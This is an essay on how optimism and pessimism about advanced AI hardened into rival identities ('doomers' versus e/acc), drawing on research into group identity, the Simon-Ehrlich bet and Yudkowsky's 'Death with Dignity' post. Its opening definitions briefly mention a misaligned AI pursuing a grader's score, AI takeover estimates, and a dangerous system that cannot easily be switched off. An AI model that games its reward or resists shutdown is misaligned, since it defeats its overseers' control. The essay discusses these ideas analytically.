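# How optimism and pessimism became rival identities in debates over advanced AI

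## What optimism and pessimism mean in arguments about AI

Optimism and pessimism about artificial intelligence (AI) are opposing expectations about how the technology will affect humanity. Optimists expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and make most people richer. Pessimists, whose opponents often call them "doomers", think it may well lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. Since about 2023, the same words have also named two camps. In November of that year, after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) introduced readers of the magazine Dazed to "the two tribes fighting for the future of AI". When someone calls a researcher a doomer, it is now often unclear whether they mean that the researcher expects catastrophe or belongs to the pessimists' camp.

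Most of the argument concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) defines the two usual terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can rapidly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as an intelligent human, or better. Artificial superintelligence can learn to do them far better than an intelligent human.

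Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what people intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, such as a high score from whoever grades its work. Nielsen points out that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because a dictator or a doomsday cult could still use an obedient, extremely powerful system to do immense damage.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which everyone survives but lives permanently under the rule of machines, or of a few people who own the machines, could therefore count as an existential catastrophe.

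People in the field compress their views into one number, p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Waite describes the term as a kind of dark joke, and it is also imprecise. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents estimates that Christiano, an alignment researcher, once published: a 22% chance that AI takes over, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Any of the three could accurately be called his p(doom). The 20% figure combines 11 percentage points from an AI takeover with 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars.

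### Forecast, temperament, policy and membership

"Optimist" can describe a person's forecast (things will probably go well), temperament (hopeful, inclined to try), preferred policy (build faster) or membership of a group. "Pessimist" has the same four uses. None of these implies the others, but in conversation people switch between them without noticing, because it seems natural that someone who expects the worst would also be gloomy, want to slow down and associate with like-minded people.

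Take the forecast and the policy. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if development continues at its present speed. One thinks a ten-year pause would let alignment research catch up and cut the chance to 4%. The other thinks careful developers would obey the pause and careless ones would ignore it, so that the chance would rise to 13%, while patients went on dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe at present speed, *q* for the chance after a pause, *L* for the size of the loss and *C* for the cost of waiting. A pause is worth having when

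(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

For the first person, *p* − *q* is 6 points, so a large enough *L* justifies almost any delay. For the second, it is minus 3 points, so no value of *L* can justify one. Both have the same p(doom), which is *p*, but *p* alone does not determine how fast AI development should go. Someone at 60% may oppose a pause because they think it would be useless, and someone at 2% may want one because they think it would help and have few downsides.

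A low p(doom) may come from confidence that people will handle superintelligence well, or from doubt that superintelligence is coming. Someone who thinks the dangerous technology has a 20% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, has a p(doom) of 10%. So does someone who is certain it will arrive but thinks it has a 10% chance of causing disaster. The journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) that most so-called optimists "are superintelligence skeptics", and that few of those who raised safety concerns were saying that humanity is doomed.

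A forecast usually includes a guess about how people will respond. Someone may put the risk at 5% because they expect governments to step in, and believe it would be 50% if governments did nothing. That 5% is not a reason for governments to do nothing, because it depends on them acting.

People's temperaments also don't always match their forecasts. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and describes himself as singing the praises of progress, hesitated to call himself an optimist. His Roots of Progress essay *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism* distinguishes two meanings of the word. Descriptive optimism is the expectation that an outcome will be good. Prescriptive optimism is "the decision to work to make good outcomes happen", whatever one expects. Writing during the coronavirus pandemic, Crawford was mildly optimistic about the fight against the virus and fairly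 pessimistic about American politics, since descriptive optimism ought to vary with the facts. His prescriptive optimism did not vary, because he regarded it as a choice and a moral attitude. Crawford traces the combination of descriptive pessimism and prescriptive optimism to the French novelist Romain Rolland, whose idea was later echoed by the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci and survives as the motto "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will".

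The economist Paul Romer draws a slightly different distinction in *Conditional Optimism*. He describes complacent optimism as the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism as the feeling of a child who sees that with some wood, some nails and some help there could be a treehouse. Conditional optimism is still a forecast, but it depends on what people do. Many AI pessimists also think AI could go very well if people take certain steps, and they differ from conditional optimists only in how likely they think people are to take them.

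People who are determined to solve the problem can still disagree about the solution. When fear of AI reached the major newspapers, Crawford complained in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* that the issue was splitting people into two camps, one pessimistic "often to the point of fatalism or defeatism", the other optimistic to the point of complacency. He wanted people to admit the risks and work on them without stopping progress. A reader on LessWrong replied that a problem-solver who thinks safe AI is possible but very hard might well try to halt development until someone had worked out how to do it. The reply seems right, because Crawford's preference for continuing rests on a view of how hard the problem is, which a determination to solve it can't provide.

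Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch who ran OpenAI for a few days during the November 2023 upheaval, was optimistic about technology in general but feared human-level AI. On 25 August 2023, answering someone who had called doomerism "primitive", he posted that he was a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. (E/acc is effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats faster technological growth as a moral aim.) When he took the OpenAI job, Vice collected his other posts in *‘I’m a Doomer’*. In them he called himself a techno-optimist who also saw a chance that human-level AI would be catastrophically dangerous. He wanted to slow AI development rather than pause it, from a speed of 10 to 1 or 2. He had described accelerationists that April as a movement "that rejects reality", though he shared their views on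 nearly every other technology.

On 18 November, Shear also posted a chart that defined a doomer as someone who wants to slow research on AI's capabilities. Six days later, Waite defined a doomer as someone with a high p(doom). Both uses were correct, although Shear's referred to a policy preference and Waite's to a forecast.

### How a belief becomes a badge

Unlike a forecast, a temperament or a policy position, membership in a group requires other people. Psychologists have studied for half a century how little it takes to create that membership.

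In 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel ran a series of experiments in Bristol with 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, he divided them into groups, supposedly by how they estimated numbers of dots. In another version the boys stated a preference between paintings by Klee and by Kandinsky. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the experimenters assigned the groups at random and privately told each boy only his own group. Each boy then divided money among anonymous others by choosing from tables of paired payments. Some choices maximised the total, some were fair, and some gave the boy's own group less than it could have had but left it further ahead of the other group. The boys consistently favoured their own group, even when that reduced the joint total, although they had nothing personally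 to gain and the groups had no history or quarrel.

Later researchers have reproduced this favouritism fairly reliably. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a study that found it in all 20 countries tested, though its strength varied. They also cite a review of four decades of experiments, in which the bias grew when people believed they had chosen their group or when the experimenters made the other group look immoral. Both conditions hold in the AI dispute, because people join its camps by opinion and each camp has a theory that implies the other is risking millions of lives. But the boys in the original experiments were handing out small sums and had no dispute with each other, so the experiments show how easily favouritism starts but offer little evidence of how bitter it becomes among people who do.

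Tajfel was studying social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. Political scientists call dislike and distrust between two such groups affective polarisation, and they distinguish it from disagreement over policy. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scored political conversations between people and chatbots for emotional charge and for extremity of opinion, and found that the two were only weakly correlated (0.19 to 0.23, where 1 would mean that they always rise together).

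Most research on affective polarisation concerns parties, but the closest precedent for doomers and accelerationists is Britain's Leavers and Remainers, two groups that formed around the single question of whether to leave the European Union. *Divided by the Vote* (Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley, 2020) studied them after the 2016 referendum. Their names came from the Electoral Commission, which chose "Leave" and "Remain" to make the ballot clear. A year before the vote, fewer than one Briton in ten named the EU among the country's two most important issues. About two years later, in September 2017, 75% of people in one survey called themselves Leavers or Remainers, while 74% identified with any party. Remainers rated their own side 3.9 out of 5 for virtues such as honesty and intelligence, but rated Leavers 2.4. Only 30% of Remainers and 45% of Leavers would have been happy for their child to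 marry someone from the other side.

Once a belief marks membership in a group, it may also distort how people interpret evidence. The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, and the argument for it starts from incentives. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a person with the wrong opinion can lose friends, standing and even work. That gives each person an incentive to believe what their group believes. The incentive is probably different for a researcher at an AI company, whose judgement may affect what the company builds, though the researcher also has more friends and income at stake.

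Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 American adults in a 2013 working paper, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They asked each person to interpret a table of results from an invented study. Reading it correctly required comparing ratios. Suppose 200 patients who used a skin cream got better and 80 got worse, while without the cream 100 got better and 20 got worse. The largest number is the 200 who improved with the cream, but the untreated patients did better, by 5 to 1 against 2.5 to 1. Some people saw a table like this about a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately, whichever answer was correct. For the gun ban table, skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics, so the most numerate liberals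 and conservatives ended up furthest apart.

That last result became famous but has not held up well. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), on Kahan's own site, questioned whether an early failure to reproduce it was a convincing replication, and Kahan and a co-author blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed that objection with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original team had agreed was good enough. Across five political topics, numerate people read the table better whether or not they liked the answer. The study still found the simpler effect, with people 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the table right when the right answer suited their side.

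Part of such a gap might come from what people already believed about the topic rather than from group loyalty. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) find that the earlier evidence confuses the two throughout. When Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for prior beliefs, the gap shrank only to about 8 points. But *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, a surprising result for such partisan subjects. The safest reading is that group loyalty biases judgement modestly on some questions, and that cleverness neither reduces nor increases the bias. Kahan and colleagues themselves thought that very few factual questions become symbols of a group, and Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

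### Evidence that a label has become an identity

Hobolt and colleagues require a group in this sense to meet three conditions at once, so sharing an opinion is not enough. All three conditions also apply to AI.

People must identify with the label. In the British surveys, researchers asked whether respondents said "we" rather than "they" about their side, and whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult. Self-described doomers and accelerationists could be asked the same questions. A label that only opponents and journalists use would not meet this requirement, however often it appeared in print.

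For optimism and pessimism to count as rival identities, each side must also think worse of the other as people. Rating opponents as dishonest or selfish, or refusing to hire or work with them, is evidence of this, while calling their arguments mistaken is ordinary disagreement. The evidence is stronger if the hostility is out of proportion to the difference between the two sides' forecasts.

The identity must also influence judgements that ought to be independent of it. Leavers rated the British economy's performance over the previous year almost three-quarters of a point higher than Remainers did on a five-point scale, even after the researchers controlled for party. For AI, an experimenter could show both camps the same safety test, reverse the reported result for half of each camp, and see whether people judged the method by its result. The experimenter would first have to measure prior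 beliefs, since someone with good reasons to expect one result may fairly examine the opposite one more closely.

People should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and a label that only describes a forecast should change with it. Someone whose p(doom) falls from 50% to 5%, but who still accepts the label "doomer" and keeps the same friends and enemies, is using the word as the name of a group.

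## Earlier quarrels over technology and AI, 1972 to 2022

Much of the quarrel over AI repeats an older one about whether economic growth would exhaust the planet's resources. In March 1972 Donella Meadows and three colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*, a study commissioned by the Club of Rome. They used a computer model to project what would happen if population and consumption kept growing exponentially while resources stayed finite. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had popularized a similar warning in his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*.

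The economist Julian Simon thought people who predicted resource shortages had misunderstood scarcity. When a material runs short, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it or invent a substitute. More people also meant more inventors, so Simon regarded population growth as a triumph.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

Ehrlich had said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon replied in *Social Science Quarterly* with a bet that was easier to settle. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their prices would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, at the prices of 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the basket was worth more than $1,000 ten years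 later, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket was worth less.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the real fall in the basket's value at 36%. Ehrlich's payment implies a fall of 58%, but the two figures agree if he paid in 1990 dollars, because American consumer prices had risen by nearly 60% over the decade.

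Ehrlich, the pessimist, had picked the metals himself and lost on every one, which made a good story. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, found the story in most environmental economics textbooks and in many opinion articles against environmental regulation. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, nearly every obituary mentioned the bet, according to a friend's tribute on Legal Planet, *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026). A columnist at Reason magazine called him "History's Wrongest Man".

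Simon was lucky in his decade, however. Kiel and colleagues ran the same bet over all 98 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2007, and Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. Our World in Data compared each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. The arithmetic of the basket may explain part of the difference. In a basket like Ehrlich's, with $200 of each metal, a metal that doubles in price adds $200, while one that halves takes away only $100, so volatile prices can raise the basket's value even without an upward trend.

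The real prices of the five metals have shown hardly any long-run trend and are about the same as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This supports Simon's view of metals much better than the bet did.

It is less clear whether the metals bet supports optimism about anything else. Simon wanted a rematch, and Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the number of species. Simon refused because he thought the trends said too little about human welfare. He would have lost on 11 of the 15. Donella Meadows told the story of the metals alongside one that few people retell, about a $100 bet on temperature records between the climate scientist James Hansen and a sceptic named Ellsaesser. Hansen won within six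 months, when 1990 turned out to be the hottest year on record.

Legal Planet argues that the two kinds of bet came out differently because copper has a price and a stable climate does not. Nobody earns more by fixing a shortage that no buyer pays for. Similarly, an AI company that sells unreliable software loses customers and has a reason to fix it, but it isn't charged for slightly raising everyone's risk of extinction. Settled bets are also a poor guide to extinction risk, because no bet on extinction can be settled in the pessimist's favor.

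### Precaution and the proactionary principle

Environmental disputes also produced the precautionary principle, a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) applies a strong version of it to AI, which he quotes from Holm and Harris, two critics of the principle. Under this version, people must take preventive measures if an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, even when the harm is unlikely and nobody has proved what would cause it. Yampolskiy therefore puts the burden on developers to prove that their systems are safe.

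The philosopher Max More, a leading transhumanist, answered in 2004 with the proactionary principle. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. More's principle starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. He argued that people should judge risks by the available science rather than by popular fears, make any restriction proportionate to the likely harm, and count the benefits that the restriction would prevent.

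More objects that precaution ignores the harm caused by waiting, which is a fair criticism of the strong version of the precautionary principle. Delaying AI could slow medical research, causing serious and irreversible harm to patients who die before a cure arrives, so the strong version would forbid both developing AI and delaying it. More's own principle is poorly suited to existential risks. People usually learn how dangerous a technology is by using it and correcting their mistakes, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to correct them. The two principles would often lead to the same decision about a new drug, because regulators can run a trial and withdraw the product. They conflict over AI because the parties disagree about whether there will be a second try. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 later attacked the precautionary principle by name.

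### How "doomer" reached AI

The word "doomer" also comes from the argument about resources. Barry Popik, who researches the origins of American words, traces its spread to a message board about peak oil, the idea that oil production would soon reach a maximum and then decline. From at least February 2005, people on the board used the word for someone who expected oil depletion to cause a recession or depression. It had been rare until then, though Popik cites an example from 1979. It soon became a put-down as well. Wiktionary's entry for *doomer* quotes the environmentalist David Holmgren, who wrote in 2009 that people who foresaw famine and war were speaking up "despite being labeled Malthusian or just 'doomer.'"

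On 16 September 2018 an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a drawing of a different sort of doomer, a depressed, alcoholic 23-year-old with "no hope of career advancement". Other users added their own versions, and the character became shorthand for despair. Unlike the peak-oil doomer, he was defined by his temperament rather than by a forecast.

When people applied "doomer" to AI, it carried both meanings. Calling a researcher a doomer could report that they had a high p(doom) and also suggest that they had a personal problem. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI pessimists gather, used "doomerism" and "doomposting" in response to a post from April 2022. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with given resources, and a large funder of work on AI risk), objects that the word turns a belief into an identity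 and so creates "not-Doomers" too. People's beliefs resemble those of the people around them, so the names described groups that already existed.

### Mars, Luddites and naysayers

Before ChatGPT, the best-known reply to fears about superintelligence was that any danger lay far in the future. In early 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years. He repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* and called himself "wildly optimistic" about a society built on machine intelligence.

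The comparison works only if superintelligence is far off and safety work can wait. Yampolskiy answers that making superintelligence safe may take longer than building it, so a long wait would be useful time for that work. By 2017 Ng had also begun to question what purpose the fears served. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he said the talk of evil AI was helping to whitewash a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs.

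The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, mocked people it saw as opposing innovation with an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early 19th century. ITIF (2015) invited the public to choose among ten nominees who had supposedly done most "to smash the engines of innovation". Most had little to do with AI. They included Ohio, for banning red-light cameras, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels. In January 2016 the "alarmists" about AI won with 27% of the vote.

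The winners of ITIF's Luddite Award included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Asked whether they were Luddites, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said "No, of course not" in the announcement by ITIF (2016), and he found it hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research. He objected that frightening talk would scare politicians and the public, and so reduce support for research. That claim about consequences could be true or false whatever Musk's character. But Atkinson also said that the two men had "given aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse. The phrase comes from the US Constitution's definition of treason, and using it turns a disagreement about risk into a question of which side a person is helping. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb".

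Musk was also the target in July 2017, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took questions on a live video. Musk had just told a meeting of American governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and called for regulation. Asked about this, Zuckerberg first said "I am optimistic", then called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible". Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, reports that Zuckerberg also told developers to be careful about what they built and how people would use it.

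Two days later Musk replied on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He did not explain what Zuckerberg had failed to understand, as SiliconANGLE (2017) pointed out. So one man had accused the other of irresponsibility, the other had answered with a charge of ignorance, and neither had dealt with the other's reasons. Zuckerberg did offer one argument, which IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* records: "If you're arguing against AI you're arguing against safer cars". It would count against someone who wanted to abolish AI, but Musk had asked for regulation, and his company Tesla was developing self-driving cars. (By Musk's own account, he had also heard the opposite complaint, when Google's Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines.)

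Reporters were already contrasting the two outlooks on AI, but they had no settled names for them. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, described one man who saw the glass as half full and another who saw it as half empty. Lui called Musk one of technology's most vocal "AI sceptics" because he was worried about AI. Four years later, Yampolskiy used "AI risk skeptic" for someone who was not worried.

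### Arguments and insults

Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety and thinks the danger is real, collected objections to that view in 2021. His main list has 35. Thirteen are technical, such as the objection that people could always switch a dangerous system off, to which Yampolskiy replies that a computer virus is already hard to switch off. Five concern priorities, five safety research, and four are ethical. He classes six as biased and two as miscellaneous.

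Only one of the 35 objections is mainly about the people who raise the alarm. It is that many safety researchers do not write code and so are not qualified to judge. The other 34 concern machines, research, consequences or other experts' opinions, although some are very weak. Yampolskiy listed a further 25 objections for future work, including one more attack on character, that AI risk researchers are uneducated, crazy or conspiracy theorists.

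The dispute was more personal than these counts suggest, because Yampolskiy was cataloguing arguments, and insults usually aren't arguments. He lists dozens of insults separately in his introduction, including "luddite", "paranoid", "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". His catalogue doesn't show how often people made each objection, but even without the insults, a reader in 2021 would have had more than 30 objections to consider.

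Yampolskiy sorts sceptics of AI risk into six types before he addresses their arguments. The types include non-experts, experts in the wrong field, people who have not read the literature and people with a conflict of interest. He compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking, and calls the more extreme sceptics "deniers". But he also calls sceptics smart and ethical, and discloses that he would benefit from more interest in AI safety. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a company's claims carefully, but it can't show that they are false. The same should apply to researchers whose funding depends on people taking the risk seriously.

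### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the pessimists' most quotable text, had once been on the other side. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), he began his career in 1996 with a manifesto for reaching the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, as fast as possible. He recanted in about 2003 after concluding that AI able to improve itself would probably cause extinction. He then spent about two decades trying to prevent that, largely at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied alignment.

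On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong that MIRI was announcing a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard to. MIRI had not solved it, and he expected other researchers' methods to fail or arrive too late. If one careful company held back, another would destroy the world a little later. He argued that since survival was "unattainable", people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

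Yudkowsky then gave dignity a unit, the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. For a chance of survival *s*, that is

log₂(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

Doubling the odds of survival adds one point from any starting point. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% is therefore worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%, although the first is a gain of a tenth of a percentage point and the second a gain of 17. The scale was meant to keep people working when ordinary probabilities made their work look useless. The aim was still to raise the probability of survival, because the log odds rise whenever that probability does.

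Most of the post is a series of imagined questions with Yudkowsky's answers. The first is whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, since giving up would not improve the odds. He tells readers not to panic, lie or abandon their ethics for a desperate scheme, and not to assume that a favourite plan will work merely because everyone is dead otherwise. He argues that if he turned out to be wrong about the problem in some fortunate way, people who had kept a clear view of reality would be best placed to use the chance. He also admits to trying "a little less hard" than before, and in the last answer he teases readers about whether the post is an April Fool's joke.

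The post drew more than 500 comments. One prominent reply began with an obscenity and said that, emotionally, the new goal was "tantamount to giving up". Another reader couldn't understand why so many people had upvoted the post. Someone else wrote that it had made them cry. Another said it had helped convince them to work on alignment, since they could no longer assume that the experts had a plan.

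A MIRI colleague then tried to clear up the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed. The colleague wrote that the title and the last answer were jokes but the pessimism was sincere, and called the claim that MIRI had given up on reducing existential risk "False, obviously". Not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Five MIRI researchers who answered a survey a year earlier had put the risk at between 66% and 98%.

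In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the strategy but objected to its name. Searches for "dying with dignity" mostly returned results about terminally ill patients who had chosen to end their lives, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. Ladish preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly does this by working out which unlikely cards could still win the game and preparing for them.

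The problem Ladish raised is why the post was so useful to critics. Defeatism means believing one will lose and deciding to stop trying. Yudkowsky stated the belief in the title and opening lines, but rejected the decision further down, in a long series of questions and a definition involving logarithms. Critics who wanted to call AI pessimists defeatists could now quote the best-known pessimist accurately and still give the wrong impression of what he was asking people to do.

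MIRI's later actions fit the body of the post better than its title. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it would now prioritize public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt development of the most advanced AI long enough for the world to find a way forward.

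## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, 2022 to 2023

In May 2022, a month after Yudkowsky announced "Death With Dignity", an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced a movement with the opposite outlook, effective accelerationism (e/acc). In a tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited people to join "this new endeavour". Several people asked bluntly what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword".

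The older accelerationism came largely from Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a process that reinforces itself and escapes human control. The founders of e/acc kept Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence but gave it a cheerful tone, and they chose a name for their movement that played on "effective altruism."

### The argument from physics

In July 2022 the founders set out their reasoning in a post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that when energy keeps flowing through matter, the matter tends to settle into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly,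 disorder).

Living things fit this description. A bacterium, for example, takes in energy and gives off heat. Two bacteria do so faster than one, so the same tendency favours whatever copies itself, which leads to evolution. Intelligence lets an organism find new sources of energy within its lifetime, whereas evolution takes many generations. The founders call companies and states "meta-organisms" that compete for resources as animals do. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilisation as a whole.

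On this view, economic growth continues a process that began in matter before there was life. The founders want to speed up this process, and they describe doing so as following the "will of the universe".

The word "exponentially" comes from a real theorem, which the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. If a process produces an amount of entropy σ, measured in suitable units, then

P(process) / P(exact reverse) = e^σ.

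Even when σ is 50, which is tiny by everyday standards, the process is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as its reverse. This is why smoke never turns back into a log. But the theorem only compares a process with its reverse. It does not rank different futures by how much energy they use. A library would produce far more entropy by burning down than by standing, yet libraries can stand for centuries. England's proposal concerns how some systems behave under some conditions, so it gives little support to the claim that the universe favors bigger economies.

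The founders' case against regulation uses a different theorem, from the biologist Ronald Fisher. Under this theorem, a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of an economy is firms that grow by 10% a year, and the other half is firms that don't grow. Average growth is 5%. A year later the faster firms make up slightly more than half of the economy, so average growth rises to 5.24%. If every firm had grown by 5%, the average would have stayed at 5%. The founders argue that regulators reduce this useful variety by making everyone do the same thing. They add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and receive information that is late and distorted.

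This resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. It is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for a new industry, but a less convincing reason to ignore a rare disaster. "Fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success at growing and multiplying, so competition would also spread a profitable practice that slightly endangered everyone. Variety helps only if some members survive the failures of others. Firms can survive a rival's bankruptcy, but they might not survive a rival's misaligned superintelligence.

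If civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to steer, it is hard to see how anyone could know it will end up somewhere good if left alone. The founders write that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process.

### From "tends to" to "should"

A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* pointed out that even a correct account of what the universe tends to do would not tell people what they ought to do. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor says he could treat it but it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. He then explains the nitrogen cycle. His explanation may be entirely true, but it gives him no reason to let her die. Philosophers often call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, which means inferring that something is good because it is natural.

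According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporters argue that fighting the universe is pointless because it will always win. This argument also undermines e/acc. If growth will happen whatever people do, nobody needs to accelerate it, and trying to slow it can't do much harm. If people can slow it, physics doesn't determine what they choose, and they need some other reason to choose growth.

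The founders also argue that people should maintain life and intelligence, which they call a "very special state of matter". They say this requires expansion, because most free energy lies beyond the solar system and a civilisation that tries to stand still will eventually fail. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong discussion, defends Jezos along similar lines. The commenter reports that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness has less value, and calls it disingenuous to accuse him of being happy for AI to kill everyone.

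This is a much better moral premise, and many AI pessimists would accept it. But it has nothing to do with thermodynamics. If consciousness is what matters, producing entropy is at best a means to it, and people have to ask whether faster AI would in fact lead to more consciousness or less. The founders answer that "zombie" intelligences, which act cleverly but feel nothing, would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They offer no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, competition could fill the universe with machines that have no experiences at all. (The founders also profess "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and some supporters would accept machines as humanity's successors.)

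The LessWrong commenter thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets can align AI. There is some reason to hope they can, because customers prefer AI that does what they ask. But most of the benefit of safer AI, like that of a stable climate, would go to people other than the buyer, so the buyer may not pay extra for it.

### How e/acc became an identity

Supporters put "e/acc" after their names on Twitter, which did not require a view on Crooks's theorem. Strangers could then see which side someone was on before that person had said anything about AI.

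The founders had come together partly by mocking effective altruists (EAs). In a live audio conversation they held with the investor Marc Andreessen in March 2023, recorded in *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said he had met bayeslord and a few others on Twitter, where they talked about the meaning of life. "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety," he recalled, and "We bonded over that." Another speaker said that the ideas had rescued them from a "nihilistic rabbit hole" about the universe eventually running down. E/acc therefore gave its members friends, opponents and some consolation.

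Admirers also described the movement in terms of its opponents. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with its founder, called e/acc a cultural counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements" and attributed its popularity to viral memes. Jezos had called it "a memetic optimism virus", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult".

The movement called its opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists". The word rhymes with "incel", a term for resentful, celibate men on the internet, so it mocks the person as well as the policy. It could apply equally to an alignment researcher who wanted a pause, an illustrator who feared for her income and an official who wanted safety tests, although the three might agree about very little. *The Religion of Techno Optimism*, a hostile essay, complains that e/acc allowed people to be only unquestioning believers or enemies.

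*Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* described looking for reasons not to identify as "an e/acc" and finding none so far. It welcomed the movement's revival of subjects from the extropian mailing lists, where transhumanists such as Max More once discussed mind uploading and settling space. Its writer called himself a radical libertarian at heart but more moderate in practice, and he clearly regarded joining the movement as a separate decision from agreeing with it. Emmett Shear, who agreed with e/acc about almost everything except human-level AI, had decided against joining.

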